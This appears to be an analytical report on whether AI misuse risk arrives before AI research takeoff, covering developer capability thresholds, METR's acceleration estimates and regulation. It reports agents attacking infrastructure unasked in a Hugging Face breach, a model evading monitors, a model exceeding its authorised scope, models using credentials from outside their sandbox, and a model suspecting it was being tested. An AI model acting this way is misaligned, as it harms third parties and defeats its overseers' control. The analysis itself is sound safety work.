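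Security practitioners tend to see the breach as an ordinary security failure at a company that had ignored warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's own tests partly support this view. The company found that running the research model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had used none of those protections in July, and had deliberately turned off Sol's filters against hacking to measure what the model could do.

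OpenAI accepts both explanations. It concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also take a middle position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They think that known methods would have prevented the attack, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs much more investment. They would rather spend additional money on control, meaning safeguards around a model, than on changing the model's tendencies. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

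Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking. They still think events have supported their expectation that danger would develop gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the reaction was fierce. This is reassuring about the July agents, but less so about later ones such as Astra, which could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

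The two readings lead to different expectations about whether the risks can be separated. If the cause was mainly a lack of precautions, developers can raise the capability level at which unrequested attacks become dangerous by monitoring their agents and isolating them properly. They would then partly control the gap between misuse and loss of control. If training itself makes agents more inclined to break out, each more capable model may need stronger safeguards than the last, and the gap could close even as security improves. The hundredfold fall under better conditions favours the first expectation for this model, but it comes from a single kind of test, which OpenAI ran after it already knew what to look for.

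Narayanan and Kapoor also treat hacking as a special case, because agents can do it from start to finish without human help. They argue that a rogue agent is not dangerous in every way at once, and that society should defend against each specific harm, including biological attacks and military uses of AI. This view fits the difference between hacking and biology in the tests. It also limits what we can conclude from the incidents, since hardly any of them involved physical work.

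They add that neither alignment nor control helps against people who set out to do harm, and that only defences further downstream can stop them. The two risks therefore need different remedies even where they require the same skills. The remedies overlap, however, for models that a company runs itself, because one monitoring system can address both risks, as Ngo argued. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 by noticing unusual activity, and OpenAI believes that similar monitoring would have caught its own agents in time. With an open model, the defence falls to people like the Hugging Face staff who revoked the passwords.

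## Which thresholds have been reached, and how long the interval may last

The leading developers test new models against capability thresholds in their own safety policies and announce when they think a model has reached one. The dates of these announcements give a rough idea of the interval between misuse risk and takeoff risk. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced reaching a total of four misuse thresholds, and Anthropic had also announced reaching its threshold for AI speeding up AI research.

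### What the developers have declared

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In hacking, it reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful flaws. It reaches Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

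| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | CB-1 | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in hacking | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in hacking | Reached |
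| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-2; doubled AI progress | Neither reached |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2; doubled AI progress | Neither reached by this model |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic as a company | Doubled AI progress | Met, on expected future progress |

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. Seven weeks later, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met that threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The day before, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two judgements are compatible because the prospectus refers to future models and the company's overall rate of progress.

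Anthropic's policy allows two ways of meeting this threshold. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. The other is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend could lead to even faster progress. The policy applies when Anthropic observes such a doubling or expects one. Expected doublings matter because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished.

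Zinner points out that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Outsiders therefore can't check the forecast behind the most important entry in the table.

### Why the order is weak evidence

The interval before the November declaration was 18 months counting from CB-1 in May 2025, or ten weeks counting from OpenAI's Critical level in hacking. If only novel biological weapons count as serious misuse, the order is reversed, because Anthropic met its threshold for faster AI research while still judging that no model had reached CB-2.

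The companies also applied different standards of proof to the two risks. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as having reached CB-1 because its tests could not rule this out. For AI research, it wanted evidence of a doubling, at least until November. The blogger thezvi objects to this in the case of Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.88 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of its 100 refits of the data gave a figure of 2 or more. If Anthropic had applied the precautionary standard it used for CB-1, it would have said that the threshold might have been reached.

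By the same standard, the date might have fallen in the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models of 15 July had already crossed METR's "early warning threshold", though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

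The starting date may be too early. Novices with mid-2025 models did little better in the laboratory than novices without them, so the precautionary declaration of May 2025 may have come well before a novice could use AI to make a weapon. If models reached the misuse threshold after that declaration and the research threshold earlier than assumed, the real interval was shorter than 18 months.

Comparing companies does not help much, because they define danger differently. Anterola and colleagues give an example from April 2026, when OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in hacking, added safeguards, started a programme to vet users and published the results. Claude Mythos Preview, released two weeks earlier, also met OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic's policy no longer had a hacking threshold for it to reach. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's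 only biology threshold, which is worded much like those Anthropic and OpenAI had treated as reached months earlier. The companies' declarations don't show whether Google's model was less capable in biology or Google was less cautious.

A company can also change what its threshold means. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already gave significant help to people working on novel weapons, as a literal reading of CB-2 required. It thought this reading missed the danger the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists new versions of both the novel-weapons threshold and the AI research threshold. By 1 September, the test was whether a model could functionally replace rare experts, and Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that this model could not.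 The revision may well have been sensible, but under the old wording someone could conclude that models had reached CB-2 by April 2026.

Some of the thresholds also mix the two risks, because they partly measure whether a model can work without human help. OpenAI counts hacking as a misuse risk, yet a model reaches its Critical level only if it can work without human intervention or from a single broad goal. A model that can do this has much of what it would need to attack on its own initiative. OpenAI's Critical level in biology similarly includes a model that can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a threat without people.

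### How near takeoff looks

Anthropic measures automation directly with an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In September 2026 it reported that the share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Claude can also lead a piece of work without having decided that it was worth doing. Also in September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining.

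The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main conclusion is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They warn that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

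Scores on Anthropic's own capability index put the pace of improvement at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. If so, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

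The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The index measures tasks with easily checked answers, on which models have improved fastest, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that employees who used the best internal model guessed it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these guesses little weight because they came from informal polls and described individual employees' speed rather than the company's.

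Even a solid doubling of research speed would not be a takeoff unless research kept getting faster. Suppose a company now makes a year's worth of progress in six months. If each such step multiplied research speed by 1.5, the next steps would take four months, then 2.7, then 1.8. All the steps together would take no more than 18 months, so the company would reach some physical limit before then. But if each step only made up for the increasing difficulty of the research, every step would take six months and there would be no takeoff. Someone who observed only the first six months could not tell these cases apart.

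METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him noting METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

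### What forecasts imply

In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Research also requires deciding what to build and interpreting results, so an automated coder would come before takeoff, and these dates give a shorter interval than a forecast of takeoff itself would.

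OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The shortest estimate is from thezvi, who wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, after METR's report, that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much slower forecasts. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The definition of AGI used there requires AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A takeoff might begin long before that, because AI research is only one of those occupations.

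| What the forecast or target concerns | Date | Interval from May 2025 | Interval from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recursive self-improvement, by naive extrapolation | Before late 2027 | Under 2.5 years | Under 14 months |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's target) | March 2028 | 2 years 10 months | 18 months |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 | About 3 years | Under 2 years |
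| Automated coder (Lifland) | Mid-2030 | About 5 years | Under 4 years |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047 to 2050 | 22 to 25 years | 21 to 24 years |

The two starting dates are those of CB-1 and OpenAI's Critical level in hacking. Using the later date shortens every interval by 16 months, which matters little for AGI but removes nearly half of the interval to OpenAI's target. A company or legislature could do a lot in three years, but the treaty that the commenter wanted in 2023 might take all three years to negotiate. For anyone who starts in December 2026, much of the interval has already passed.

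Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress more than once. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, from 2025, most experts expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but when the researchers had a model tested, it already did. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. This is some reason to prefer the earlier dates in the table. But matching experts on a test is very different from making progress self-sustaining, and a takeoff could stall for reasons that benchmarks don't measure.

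Expert surveys provide little evidence about which of the two risks comes first. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. The risks included deliberate attack with AI weapons or hacking, and "dangerous capabilities" such as deception, self-proliferation and AI development, which could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They put both risks above 10 per cent even assuming practical precautions. Saeri and colleagues accept that the categories overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both. The experts' answers therefore can't be divided into separate probabilities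 for misuse and takeoff.

### Different levels, same month

Two risks with different capability thresholds can still arrive at the same time. Many would-be misusers have to wait until they can get a capable model without effective safeguards, whereas a takeoff would probably begin inside a leading company, on models that nobody outside it has seen. METR based its estimate partly on three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026.

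Open models spread the capability for misuse. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper puts the lag at about six months. He adds that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. These estimates of the lag are based on general ability, so an open model could be further behind in biology if its developer had filtered the training data.

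Suppose that a company's internal model reaches the misuse threshold in January and a successor reaches the takeoff threshold in September. The company releases the January model in March with good safeguards, and an open model matches it six months later. The two thresholds are eight months apart inside the company, but unprotected misuse becomes possible outside it only in September, just as the takeoff begins. If AI doubled the company's pace from January, the takeoff would begin in May, four months before the open model appeared. In both cases, misuse requires less capability than takeoff, but unprotected misuse does not become possible before the takeoff begins.

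Casper expected an open model to match Mythos 5's hacking ability by around Christmas 2026. If he is right, that ability will become available without restrictions several weeks after Anthropic declared its research threshold met. He also thinks models not much stronger than Mythos 5 might be enough for large coordinated attacks on infrastructure or companies.

Theft of model weights could eliminate the lag, and companies have begun to guard against it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its model weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered this a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If stolen weights let a rival catch up sooner,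 malicious users might also get access to those weights sooner.

### How present rules divide the risks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have separate thresholds for misuse and for automated AI research, which makes sense only if a model can reach one without the other. But they disagree about how much acceleration is dangerous. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, measured over a year. OpenAI's requires a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's requires AI to have sped up progress substantially compared with the past, but doesn't include a number.

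Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can amount to the same thing. Their measure is the progress that a company makes beyond what the old pace would have brought:

extra progress = (speed-up − 1) × time

A twofold speed-up for a year gives (2 − 1) × 1, or one extra year's worth of progress. A fivefold speed-up for three months gives (5 − 1) × 0.25, which is also one year. They propose the fivefold version as a minimum standard for every company. When they applied it to Claude Mythos Preview, they found that Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on its capability index in the 134 days since Opus 4.5, 2.66 times the old pace. That is well below fivefold and amounts to about 0.6 of an extra year. The same formula gives about 0.9 for METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up over the year to October 2026.

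The proposed standard gives a late warning, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. A model's score reflects the research that produced it, and the company can then use that model to do the next round of research. They would accept this in a minimum standard that every company could agree to, but a regulator who wanted time to act would also need a forecast. To make one, the regulator would have to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

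Reaching a threshold does not oblige a company to pause. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and test its safeguards more aggressively. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but according to Zinner, Anthropic says it cannot commit to these alone. The Geek's Russian-language article *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports that Anthropic has introduced one restriction aimed directly at a takeoff. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company may not use it for research into still more powerful models, although safety research is allowed. If a new internal model follows every month or two, as happened between July and October, this trial rule would keep each model out of that research for between a quarter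 and a half of the time before the next one arrives.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, says that developers of the most advanced models must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; attacks on computers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code lists automated AI research only as a capability that may contribute to these dangers, so it has no trigger for takeoff itself. It also calls for considering a model's propensities, which most company thresholds leave out.

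California's SB 53 (2025) defines its scope by harm, covering incidents in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. For cyberattacks, the law therefore applies most clearly where misuse and misalignment are hardest to tell apart. That category would include an attack an agent launched unasked, but might exclude an AI-assisted attack in which a criminal approved every step. SB 53 doesn't cover rapid progress that has not yet harmed anyone. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks and to address risks from models used only internally, but lets them choose the thresholds.

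Amodei has since called for stronger legislation. According to Mathur, Amodei wants regulators to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, and to limit recursive self-improvement. Both proposals imply that takeoff is a danger that rules about misuse won't necessarily prevent.

### A rule triggered by misuse

Suppose a regulator required a developer to pause whenever a model became capable of serious misuse, reasoning that misuse is easier to test for than takeoff. If misuse requires less capability than takeoff, the rule gives early warning of takeoff. If both require the same capability, as the commenter claimed in 2023, the rule still triggers, but without advance warning. The rule fails if takeoff requires less capability than the kind of misuse chosen as the trigger.

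So the rule works whichever side was right in the 2023 exchange, unless both overlooked the possibility of a system that can drive AI research but is of little use to an attacker. Such a system is unlikely if the trigger for the pause is hacking ability, which draws on the same software skills as AI research, but quite possible if the trigger is biology. A company could even avoid the pause deliberately by filtering biology out of its training data while its models kept improving at AI research.

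Judging by the declared dates, the choice of trigger greatly affects when a company would have had to stop. A rule based on CB-1 would have stopped Anthropic in May 2025, 18 months before it met its research threshold. Many people would have thought this far too early, especially after the laboratory trial. A rule based on Critical hacking ability would have stopped OpenAI on 1 September 2026, ten weeks before Anthropic declared its research threshold met. A rule based on CB-2 would not have stopped Anthropic by December 2026, even though it had made that declaration by then.

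The rule would also have to cover models that a company has not released. A regulator who tested only released models in the autumn of 2026 would have missed the internal ones that showed the acceleration most clearly. Adding a trigger for automated research would cover the cases in which takeoff comes first. Outsiders would find that trigger harder to check than a test of hacking ability, because they would need access to a company's internal records.

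### A release stopped by propensity

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, despite judging it Critical in hacking, but had limited access to its full hacking abilities to a small group. OpenAI therefore withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of a dangerous propensity rather than a capability threshold.

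This makes sense, because restricting access protects against malicious users but does little against a model that exceeds its instructions when working for honest users. Capability still matters to the decision, because a weak model that acted outside its task would only be a nuisance, and OpenAI could probably have released it. A rule based only on misuse capability would have treated the two Astra models much alike.

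A model's propensity to misbehave can also fall while its capability grows. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and the more capable Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. On these figures, Mythos 5.2 is less likely than its predecessors to break out unasked, though its greater capability makes it more dangerous in a criminal's hands. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.
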